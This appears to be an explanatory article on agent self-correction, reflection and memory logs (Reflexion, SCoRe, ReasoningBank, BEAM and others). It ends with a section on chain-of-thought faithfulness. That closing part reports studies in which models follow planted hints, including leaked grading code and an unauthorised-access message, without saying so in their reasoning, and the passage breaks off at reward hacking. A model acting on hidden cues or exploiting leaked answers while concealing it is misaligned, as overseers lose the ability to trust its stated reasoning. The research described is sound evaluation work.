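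The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Its score rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search for the articles, and from 68% to 80% when it was given the relevant text. But a grader compared every answer with the reference answer and allowed a retry only if they didn't match, the same use of the answer key that Huang and colleagues criticised. Correct answers were never retried, so the score couldn't fall, and the result doesn't show that the model could tell when it was wrong.

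Reflexion didn't help StarChat Beta, a weaker open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons were unhelpful. They suggest that the method fails when a task requires trying very different approaches.

### Is it the lesson or the retry?

A second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance, so an experiment has to separate the effect of reviewing the failure from the effect of retrying. Shinn and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems.

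| Version | Model writes and runs tests | Model writes a lesson | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | No | No | 60% |
| Lesson only | No | Yes | 52% |
| Tests only | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not stop when its code was right, and its edits made the results worse. This resembles the unaided review that Huang and colleagues studied. Running tests and retrying without a lesson brought no improvement, so the tests and the lesson both seem necessary. But each 8-point difference is only four problems and could easily be chance.

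In the HotpotQA experiment, adding a written lesson to the raw record of the previous attempt improved accuracy by 8 points over using the record alone. Agents that simply retried never corrected a question they had failed the first time, although the program sampled their answers with some randomness. This is surprising, because random sampling usually produces an occasional right answer.

Plain retries did much better in *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025). Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. In half of the sessions the models had to invent puzzles, and in the other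 half they had to find existing trick questions that weren't already in the test.

Three language models judged every question, and any one of them could reject it. For each rejected question, the model wrote an explanation of the failure, a list of keywords and step-by-step instructions. It then tried again using each of these separately, and once more with only a request to replace the question. Questions that had already passed still counted, so the score couldn't fall.

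On average, the share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Replacing each failed question with an independent second attempt, with the same 23.0% chance of passing, would have raised the share almost as much, to 40.7% (0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230).

This share rose from 17.2% to 28.1% when the models invented puzzles, slightly less than the 31.4% expected from independent draws. When they looked for existing questions, it rose from 28.9% to 60.2%, well above the expected 49.4%. The second attempt therefore did better than an independent draw when the models could use material they already knew. Weatherhead and colleagues found that the plain retry was statistically indistinguishable from the keywords and the instructions. The explanations did best, but by only about one valid question.

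When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 85.4% of 567 cases, compared with 74.7% expected from how common each kind of failure was. The rate was 88.8% after a plain retry and between 83.6% and 84.7% with the three kinds of written advice, so the advice did little to prevent a repeat. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, wrongly stating that it wasn't part of the test. On its second attempt, it chose the same riddle and gave the same justification. The judges also made mistakes, and they agreed only moderately with human labels.

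Weatherhead and colleagues report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models did, 0.036 compared with 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are inconsistent with an overall gain of 0.211. Their averages for each model give a gain of about 0.22 for both groups, which supports their finding that reasoning models had no advantage, but not that they gained less.

### When the evaluator is wrong

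Reflexion lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MBPP, another set of Python problems, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong solutions that passed tests the model had written. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

But a false pass can't push accuracy below the baseline by itself, because a single attempt would have submitted the same wrong answer. To lower accuracy, the review has to turn right answers into wrong ones, and that starts with a false alarm. False alarms were common. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 59% on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval were actually right. Shinn and colleagues consider false alarms the safer error, because the model may notice that the test is wrong and leave its code alone. The MBPP result suggests that it doesn't always do so, although the 3-point drop could also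 reflect chance differences between first attempts.

A grader with the answer key can also mislead the model. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *MAR* that exact matching on HotpotQA often rejected correct answers because of a synonym or a difference in punctuation. The model then has to write a lesson explaining a mistake it didn't make. In one case, the model gave an answer with the right meaning, and the rejection led it to switch to a different one.

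An imperfect evaluator can still be useful if it rarely rejects right answers. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), GPT-3.5 rewrote an answer only when a verifier judged it wrong, using stored reflections as guidance. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, this repaired 38.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones. A comparison method that ran for four rounds repaired 8.8% and spoiled 14.0%. At these rates, the first method repairs more answers than it spoils if the model's initial accuracy is below about 90%, while the second does so only below about 39%.

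### Lessons that repeat the mistake

If the same model writes the answer and the lesson, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way both times. Ozer and colleagues repeated Reflexion's main experiments and got similar but mostly smaller gains. GPT-3.5's score on HotpotQA rose from 32% to 44%, compared with 34% to 51% in the original experiment. GPT-4's score on HumanEval rose from 81.7% to 89.4%.

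In the logs, the lessons often restated the faulty reasoning or defended it with a new error. On HumanEval, the system sometimes produced the same incorrect loop or off-by-one error on every attempt. A lesson that repeats or defends a mistake may be worse than no lesson, because it puts the mistake back in the context as advice.

Their multi-agent version replaces the single reflection with a debate. Several copies of the model, each assigned a different role such as sceptic or logician, diagnose the failure and respond to one another's diagnoses for up to two rounds. Another copy then acts as judge and turns the debate into one lesson. With GPT-3.5 in every role, accuracy rose from 44% to 47% on HotpotQA and from 76.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval.

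The first gain is three questions out of 100, and both versions relied on the same external grader. The debate also uses many more model calls than a single reflection, so a fair test would give ordinary Reflexion or plain retries the same number of calls. On HumanEval, the researchers allowed three attempts with the debate but only two when they repeated the original method. If the 76.4% comes from two attempts, the debate's extra attempt could account for some of the gain.

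### Training a model to revise

The experiments described so far did not change the model's weights. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train Gemini models to improve their answers on a second attempt. The training algorithm had access to the correct answers, but at test time the model got only its first answer and an instruction to fix any error it might contain.

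They first tried supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of successful corrections. It failed for two reasons. The examples contained mistakes made by an earlier version of the model, and learning to fix those didn't carry over to the trained model's own mistakes. The model also tended to learn to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved the first problem but not the second, because a model can earn just as much reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right as by learning to correct a wrong one.

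SCoRe addresses this in two stages. The first stage rewards right answers on the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. This gives the model wrong answers to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally larger than 1. The bonus is α for changing a wrong answer to a right one, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero if the answer stays right or stays wrong.

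With α above 1, going from wrong to right earns more in total than being right twice, which could reward a model for getting its first answer wrong. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, because first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Kumar and colleagues give repairs and damage as shares of all problems. Dividing them by the number of answers that started out wrong or right gives the rates in the formula:

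| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate a | Damage rate b | Helps if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 46% |
| Supervised training on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 62% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

After SCoRe training, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe therefore mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained model still corrected some mistakes. In one problem, it first calculated 4 × 6 × 8 modulo 7 as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder,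 1, multiplied again and got the right answer, 3.

Both stages contributed to the gain from the second attempt, which fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. On HumanEval, SCoRe raised accuracy from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, even though its training used a different set of programming problems. Most of that improvement came from correcting wrong first attempts, which SCoRe did on 15.2% of all the problems, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

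With SCoRe, revising attempts also improved accuracy more than sampling extra ones. With a budget of 32 responses per maths problem, a majority vote over 32 separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 attempts, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may help less.

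## Can a log of successes and failures help with new tasks?

Reflexion reuses each lesson on the task that produced it, where the mug and the lamp are still on desk 1. A log that covers many tasks has to help an agent (a language model that works in steps by clicking links or running commands) with a problem it hasn't met before. A useful entry must therefore leave out details like the desk number and keep what was general about the mistake.

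ExpeL, an early system of this kind from 2023, extracts reusable lessons from successful and failed attempts, as *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes. It builds its log beforehand and doesn't change it while solving new tasks. Many later systems add to their logs after every task.

### How a lesson reaches a different task

Suppose a customer asks an agent on a shopping site for the date of her first order. The agent opens the account page, finds a table headed "Recent orders" and gives the earliest date in it. The table shows only the last five orders, so the answer is wrong, and an evaluator marks the attempt as a failure. A language model then reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson: "A summary table may leave out older items. Before answering a question about the first item or the total, open the full history and check every page." The program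 stores the lesson with the task that led to it.

Later, another customer asks how much he spent on garden tools last year. The program searches the log, finds the task about the first order and adds its lesson to the context. Without the lesson, the agent might write, "The account page lists two garden orders, so I'll add those up." With it, the agent is more likely to write, "This table may not show every order, so I'll open the full history first." The lesson changes only the context and leaves the model's weights as they were.

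These details are invented, but *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. Two agents had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at the recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with a log followed an earlier hint, opened the full order history and found the right date.

For every task, the program repeats the same cycle: it retrieves entries, lets the agent act, gets a verdict, extracts lessons and stores them. Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program computes an embedding q for the new task and compares it with the embedding qᵢ of each task in the log:

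similarity(q, qᵢ) = (q · qᵢ) / (‖q‖ ‖qᵢ‖)

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. It measures how alike two descriptions are, not whether the old lesson applies. For example, a request for the first order and a request for the latest order look almost identical, but only the request for the first order needs the full history.

### Whole records or short lessons

A program can store the full record of what an agent saw and did, or only a lesson drawn from it. A survey, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), favours lessons. It notes that agents tend to follow records of past successes closely, so a small change in the situation can lead them to make errors. Full records also take up a lot of context. *REM* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents whose entries are about a hundredth as long as the original record, and attributes the system's gains to this compact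 form.

But a lesson is a model's interpretation of what happened, and it may be wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, therefore recommend keeping only records and outcomes, and writing fresh guidance from them for each new task. Of the designs they compared, this one had the highest overall success on unseen tasks and used the fewest model calls on average. It also lets the model interpret a record once it knows the new task, whereas a model that writes a lesson straight after an attempt has to guess what will matter later.

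### ReasoningBank

ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in September 2025, stores each task with a record of the attempt and up to three lessons, but shows the agent only the lessons. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short text with the reasoning or advice. To produce the lessons, the model is prompted to explain why an attempt succeeded, or why it failed and how to prevent the failure. The lessons must not be tied to a particular website or request.

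The model that did the task also judges its own attempt, without using correct answers, based on the request, the actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply. It then writes lessons, which the program adds to the log without merging or deleting anything. For a new task, the program retrieves the lessons from the single most similar earlier task. The prompt instructs the agent to discuss in its chain of thought, before acting at each step, whether it wants to use each lesson.

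Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a coding platform, and on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix. The log started empty, and the agent worked through the tasks one after another.

| Benchmark and model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank | Average steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
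| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 and 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 and 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 and 7.3 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 and 27.5 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 and 19.8 |

The researchers summarise these results as a relative improvement of up to 20% with up to 16% fewer steps, but the two figures come from different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena rose by 8.3 points from 40.5%, a relative gain of 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took 16% fewer steps. Token use per task rose by only about 4%.

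They also compared ReasoningBank with Synapse, which reuses whole records of past successes, and gave both systems the same retrieval and storage methods. On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 3.7 to 6.7 points higher, depending on the model. This favours short lessons over whole records, but they didn't test writing new guidance from the records each time.

The evidence that lessons carry over to very different tasks is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points on WebArena tasks that involve several websites, but there are only 29 such tasks, so the gain is one or two tasks per model. On 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains in the Mind2Web benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct steps rose from 31.9% to 36.6%, but its share of completed tasks rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%, or from about 9 tasks to 15.

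#### What the failures add

On the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory. Lessons from successes alone raised this by 7.5 points to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it another 3.2 points to 49.7%. The second gain is only six tasks, and chance could explain part of it because the program sampled the agent's responses with some randomness.

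Adding records of failed attempts did little to help the other systems. Synapse rose from 40.6% to 41.7%, and a system that stores reusable workflows fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A failed attempt is a poor example to follow unless the context includes an explanation of what went wrong.

More lessons didn't help either. Success on the shopping tasks peaked at 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, then fell to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest extra lessons bring in noise or conflicting advice.

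#### Lessons or more attempts?

On the same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory raised its success rate only from 39.0% to 42.2% by making five attempts at each task and choosing the best one itself. It did better with a single attempt using ReasoningBank.

However, at least one of the agent's five attempts without memory was right on 52.4% of tasks. The agent may therefore have already been able to solve many of the tasks that the lessons seemed to make possible, and the lessons may have made it more reliable. They probably did more than improve reliability, because at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62.1% of tasks when the agent had lessons and compared its attempts to write better lessons.

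### CoMem and BEAM

ReasoningBank picks lessons by similarity and passes them on unchanged. In two systems from October 2026, CoMem instead rewrites past experience for the task at hand, and BEAM estimates which lessons are worth retrieving. Both train an additional component without changing the model that solves the tasks, so some of what they learn is stored in that component's weights rather than in the log.

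| | ReasoningBank | CoMem | BEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log holds | Lessons and the records behind them | Repaired and unrepaired failures, with reflections | Lessons |
| Source of the verdict | The same model | Tests, a correctness signal or an answer judge | The correct answer, or running the code |
| What training adds | Nothing | A model that writes warnings | A model that estimates a lesson's value |
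| What the agent reads | Lessons from the most similar task | New warnings about the current task | Selected lessons and a synthesis of them |

In *CoMem*, Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) first let a model attempt each training task up to three times. They discard any task the model solves on its first attempt. If the model fails at first but later succeeds, they log the wrong attempt, the reflection on it and the working solution. If it never succeeds, they log the last attempt and the reflection on it.

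For a new task, the program retrieves one repaired failure and one unrepaired failure from similar tasks. The trained component reads both and writes "failure hypotheses", specific guesses about how an attempt at the new task might go wrong. The agent gets these warnings before its first attempt, whereas Reflexion can offer a lesson only after a failure. If the attempt fails, the agent gets a new set of hypotheses, usually based on a different pair of past cases.

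Shen and colleagues compared CoMem with two other methods, DoT-Bank and ParamMem. DoT-Bank adds records of similar solved tasks to the agent's reflections. ParamMem adds both records and advice from a trained model that hasn't read the records. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-4B | MATH | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 72.9% | 73.4% | 32.6% | 74.6% | 36.3% |
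| Reflexion | 85.7% | 80.4% | 43.7% | 87.4% | 63.5% |
| DoT-Bank | 87.8% | 85.3% | 50.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| ParamMem | 92.3% | 92.0% | 53.5% | 92.4% | 80.6% |
| CoMem | 93.1% | 95.3% | 54.7% | 92.4% | 78.6% |

CoMem accounts for less than half of the rise from the first row to the last. All the methods below the first row allow retries after feedback, and Reflexion alone accounts for 13 of the 20 points gained on MATH. CoMem scored 0.7 points higher than ParamMem on MATH and 3.3 higher on HumanEval+, but 2.0 lower on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With the larger Qwen3-8B, CoMem led on all five benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.2 points.

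A side experiment is more informative about how models use stored experience. Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten sets of hypotheses for each HumanEval+ problem and measured how much the sets differed. Neither giving the untrained model past cases to read nor training it without them changed the variety much, but training it to write from past cases increased the variety substantially. So putting past cases in the context may not be enough to make a model use them.

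#### How much to trust each lesson

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, start from the problem that a lesson may be good advice for one task and bad advice for another. Their example is a note recommending a recursive search, which works on small inputs but runs out of memory on large ones. A lesson's overall success rate also doesn't show how many trials it is based on, so a lesson that worked in its only trial has a higher rate than one that worked in 97 trials out of 100.

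BEAM, their system, represents the chance that a lesson will help with the current task as a probability distribution:

v ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α / (α + β)

Here α reflects evidence that the lesson helps and β evidence that it doesn't. With no evidence, both are 1 and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If BEAM simply counted results, one success in one trial would give Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 67% and a wide spread, while 97 successes in 100 trials would give Beta(98, 4), with a mean of 96% and a narrow spread. Instead, the trained component predicts α and β from the wording of the task and the lesson. The program then draws a random value from each lesson's distribution and retrieves the lessons with the highest draws, so it sometimes tries a lesson with little evidence behind it.

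To learn whether a lesson helped, BEAM repeats the task without it:

Aᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ

R is 1 if the agent succeeds with all the retrieved lessons and 0 if it fails, and R₋ᵢ is the result with lesson i removed. Suppose the agent succeeds with three lessons, still succeeds without the first, but fails without the second. The first lesson scores 0 and the second scores 1. A lesson whose removal turns a failure into a success scores −1.

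This is a test of causal dependence built into the memory. It has the usual weakness of deletion tests, because two lessons that give the same advice both score 0 even if the advice was essential. Chance can also change a single result. BEAM partly compensates by combining Aᵢ with the success rate in the runs that kept the lesson.

Xu and colleagues compared BEAM with five other retrieval and memory methods on maths, science, philosophy, general knowledge and programming. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, BEAM averaged 53.44%, compared with 49.51% for the best other method and 48.24% with no memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 54.57%, 52.14% and 48.56%. Two of the five other methods scored slightly lower with DeepSeek than using no memory, so a log can make an agent perform worse.

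BEAM's lead may come only partly from better choices of lessons. The system samples several attempts at a task, and Xu and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which every method got three attempts, which suggests that the number differed between methods in the main comparison. BEAM also learns from the correct answer after each task, although only for use on later tasks, while ReasoningBank doesn't receive correct answers.

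### Notes during one long task

An agent may also need a log within a single task. *REM* describes coding agents that run unattended for hours and take hundreds of steps. The full text may not fit in the context, or the program running the agent may remove older parts to save money. Before that happens, the agent can write what it has learned to a file, much as a person writes down a carry in long addition. It might write, "The payment tests need the local database, so start it first. A longer timeout didn't fix the crash." After the older text is gone, the agent can reread the file and avoid trying a longer timeout again.

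A mistake in such a note can be harder to correct than an error planted in a short chain of thought, where the question and the earlier correct steps are still in the context. If the agent changed the wrong timeout setting, its note about the timeout is false, and the program may have removed the output that would have shown the mistake.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) addresses this with written instructions for the agent. It should consult its experience when it starts or resumes work, gets an unexpected result or stops making progress. It should check whether the conditions behind an earlier lesson still hold, and treat a new conclusion as a hypothesis until evidence supports it. If a current observation contradicts what it has stored, the agent should trust the observation. If its approach is still sound, it should continue without a separate reflection.

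According to *REM*, the value of a log entry also depends on what the agent is doing when it recalls the entry, so the system decides during the task when to recall an entry and when to drop one. In the paper's experiments, these controls mainly prevented harm.

### How a log does harm

Using a false lesson can create evidence that seems to support it. Suppose the log includes a mistaken lesson that an agent should log out and back in before every search. The agent follows it and still completes the task, so the judge records a success. The model that extracts lessons from that record then stores the routine again, now as a strategy that worked. The log now has two entries that look like independent evidence but come from the same mistake.

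Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the original entry doesn't solve the problem, because the model can derive the same false rule from any attempt that followed it. Unreliable verdicts make error reproduction more likely. In ReasoningBank's shopping tasks, the judge was right about only 72.7% of attempts, so about a quarter were logged with the wrong label.

#### Copying old answers

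Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the damage in logs that store whole attempts. They tested three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another predicted a safe path for a car, and the third identified attacks on a network. Each log started with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers varied the rule for adding more.

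| What the program adds to the log | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, by 8 points in the driving task. The likely cause is what Xiong and colleagues call experience following. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. This helps if the old answer was right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error and the program stores the result as another example.

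To check that the stored errors were to blame, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples. This gap widened as the log grew when the program stored every attempt, or every attempt that a language model approved, but it closed when the program stored only attempts that met the correct standard.

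A correct record can also be a bad example, because two tasks may look alike but need different solutions, such as finding the first order and finding the latest one. Xiong and colleagues found that some records often matched new tasks closely but didn't lead to similar outputs, which they call misaligned experience replay. In these cases, the agent had to rely more on its own reasoning.

#### Filtering and deletion

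Xiong and colleagues removed such records by tracking what happened when the agent used them. For a record that the program has retrieved f times, the rule is:

delete if f > n and (1/f) × Σ score ≤ β

The sum covers the scores on all tasks that used the record as an example. The minimum n keeps a record from being removed after one unlucky result, and β is the lowest acceptable average.

With reliable scores, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model supplied the scores, the rule brought only a small gain on health records and lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks. If the evaluator can't recognise good work, the rule also deletes useful records.

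The researchers also tried deleting entries that the program rarely retrieved. Combined with the first rule, this cut the health-record log from 1,012 entries to 248 with no loss of accuracy. Their formula for the combination deletes only entries that both rules would delete, but the combined version kept the fewest entries in every experiment, so it presumably deleted any entry that either rule would delete.

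The best filter in these results compared each attempt with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because a deployed agent usually has only a test suite, a user's complaint or another model's assessment to judge its attempts by.

#### Rewriting and ageing

Some programs save space by repeatedly merging old lessons into a shorter summary. If each rewrite kept 95% of the remaining useful details, about 36% would be left after 20 rewrites. An exception that made a rule safe to use may be lost early because it looks like a minor detail.

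*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) instead treats the context as a playbook of separate entries, and adds or edits individual entries rather than rewriting the whole text. ReasoningBank avoids the problem more simply, by never rewriting anything, but its log keeps growing and old errors stay in it.

Entries can also go out of date. A lesson about where to find a menu becomes wrong when the website moves the menu, and the log may then hold both the old advice and the new. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* warns that free-text logs are hard to check for such conflicts, and proposes storing experience as executable code.

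Xiong and colleagues tested a related kind of change by sorting tasks into three groups and giving the agent one group after another. When the log was well filtered, accuracy generally stayed close to its level without the change. But the correct answers to the tasks stayed the same. A website or codebase that changes is a harder problem, because the change can make a correct log entry false.

### Do agents use their lessons?

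A higher success rate with a log doesn't prove that the agent acted on what the entries contain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by changing the entries. They use the word "faithful", but they measure causal dependence on the stored text.

They studied four systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. In some runs they removed the stored text, in others they kept only its heading, and in others they replaced it with text about an unrelated task. They also shuffled the steps in whole records, and in lessons they corrupted key details or substituted strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

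Agents depended strongly on whole records of past attempts. In ExpeL and a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the records or replacing them with irrelevant ones made performance much worse on most tasks, while similar changes to the lessons made little difference. The pattern was the same in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, even though the larger models should have written better lessons.

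ReasoningBank gives a cleaner test because its agents read only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But agents given corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols did almost as well as those given the real lessons, and sometimes slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

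Another possible explanation is the prompt. ReasoningBank's original instructions require the agent to discuss the lessons before every action. If that instruction stays in place when symbols replace the lessons, the agent may still write more reasoning at each step, and that reasoning could produce the benefit. Keeping the instruction and comparing results with and without real lessons would help separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the instruction.

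Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar success rates when the judges were right 70% to 90% of the time. They took this as a sign that ReasoningBank is robust to wrong verdicts. The result above suggests another possible explanation, that the content of the lessons had little effect.

But the content must matter to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues kept retrieval and storage the same across three memory systems and still found clear differences between them, although the entries also differed in length and format. An agent may also do well with an irrelevant lesson because it rightly recognises that the lesson doesn't apply, which isn't a failure to use memory.

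Lessons from a log may add little on some tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on 100 questions from each of two sets that require combining facts. On the first set, it got 62 right with its normal log and between 63 and 65 with altered logs. On the second, it got 48 right with its normal log and between 43 and 47 with altered logs. The model could answer many of these questions from what it had learned in training, and differences of a few questions could be chance.

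Lessons can also change what an agent does in ways that an average doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Some agents drifted towards the goal of the old task. Others relied on a page layout that the lesson described but the current page didn't have, or stopped early because the lesson led them to expect a certain result. Drifting towards the old goal accounted for 79.2% of these failures with Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, while stopping early accounted for half of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks.

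Random variation could explain some of these failures, since an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same context. But an agent that looks for a button mentioned only in a lesson has clearly used the lesson. If lessons cause failures about as often as they cause successes, replacing them with symbols will barely change success rates, even though the agent often acts on the lessons.

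## Does the written reasoning mention what moved the answer?

A model can act on something in its context, such as a stored lesson or a user's opinion, without mentioning it in its chain of thought. To find out how often this happens, researchers add a hint to the question that points to one answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model follows it. Planted-error tests, such as those of Lanham and colleagues, instead alter the chain of thought itself to see whether the answer changes.

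### One question, with and without a hint

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Saturn. The model correctly answers C. In a new session, the researcher asks the same question but adds, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." This time the model writes, "The gas giants spin fastest. Saturn is lighter than Jupiter, so it turns more quickly," and answers D.

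The model counts as having used the hint because its answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one. If it had answered C again, the hint would have had no visible effect, and the researcher would leave the response out. A switch to B wouldn't count either, because the hint didn't point there. The score covers only the remaining responses:

F = (responses that switched to the hinted answer and mention the hint) / (responses that switched to the hinted answer)

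The chain about Saturn's weight counts in the denominator of this fraction but not in the numerator. If the model had written "The professor is probably right, so I'll choose D", the chain would have counted in both.

Researchers differ in which questions and hints they use. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, and only questions the model answers correctly without a hint, so that the model's own mistakes don't look like effects of the hint. Its questions are also open-ended, because a model guessing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

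### Hints given to Claude and DeepSeek-R1

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They put example questions in the prompt and reordered the options so that the right answer was always "A". The pattern made models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. A pattern spread over several examples is hard to put into words, so later researchers also used hints that state the answer outright.

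In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six types of hint:

- an opinion, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]";
- an earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model;
- a visual pattern, with a symbol marking the chosen option in the examples;
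- metadata, in which tags attached to the question contain the answer;
- a piece of grading code that reveals which answer it accepts;
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each chain mentioned the hint. Averaged over the six hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the relevant chains and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the higher rate, at 41% compared with 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

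Anthropic reports that the chains of thought that did not mention the hint were substantially longer on average than those that did, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The chains also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

#### Correcting for chance

Some answers change for no particular reason when a prompt changes, and a few of them will land on the hinted option. A chain can't be blamed for leaving out a hint that had no effect. Chen, Benton and colleagues estimate the number of such cases from switches to options that nobody hinted at:

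α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

corrected score = F / α, up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of options, p is the share of responses that switch to the hinted answer, and q is the share that switch to any other answer. Suppose that out of 100 responses to four-option questions, 30 switch to the hinted answer and 6 switch to one of the other two, an average of 3 each. Then about 3 of the 30 switches to the hinted answer were probably also due to chance, which makes α 27/30, or 0.9. If 9 of the 30 chains mention the hint, the raw score is 30% and the corrected score is 30% divided by 0.9, or 33%.

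The correction can only raise the score. It assumes that random switches spread evenly over the options and that the chains of thought leading to them never mention the hint.

#### Training and reward hacking

The researchers then tested whether training could raise these rates. They used reinforcement learning to train an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would state more of its reasons there. Relative to their starting values, the rates first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

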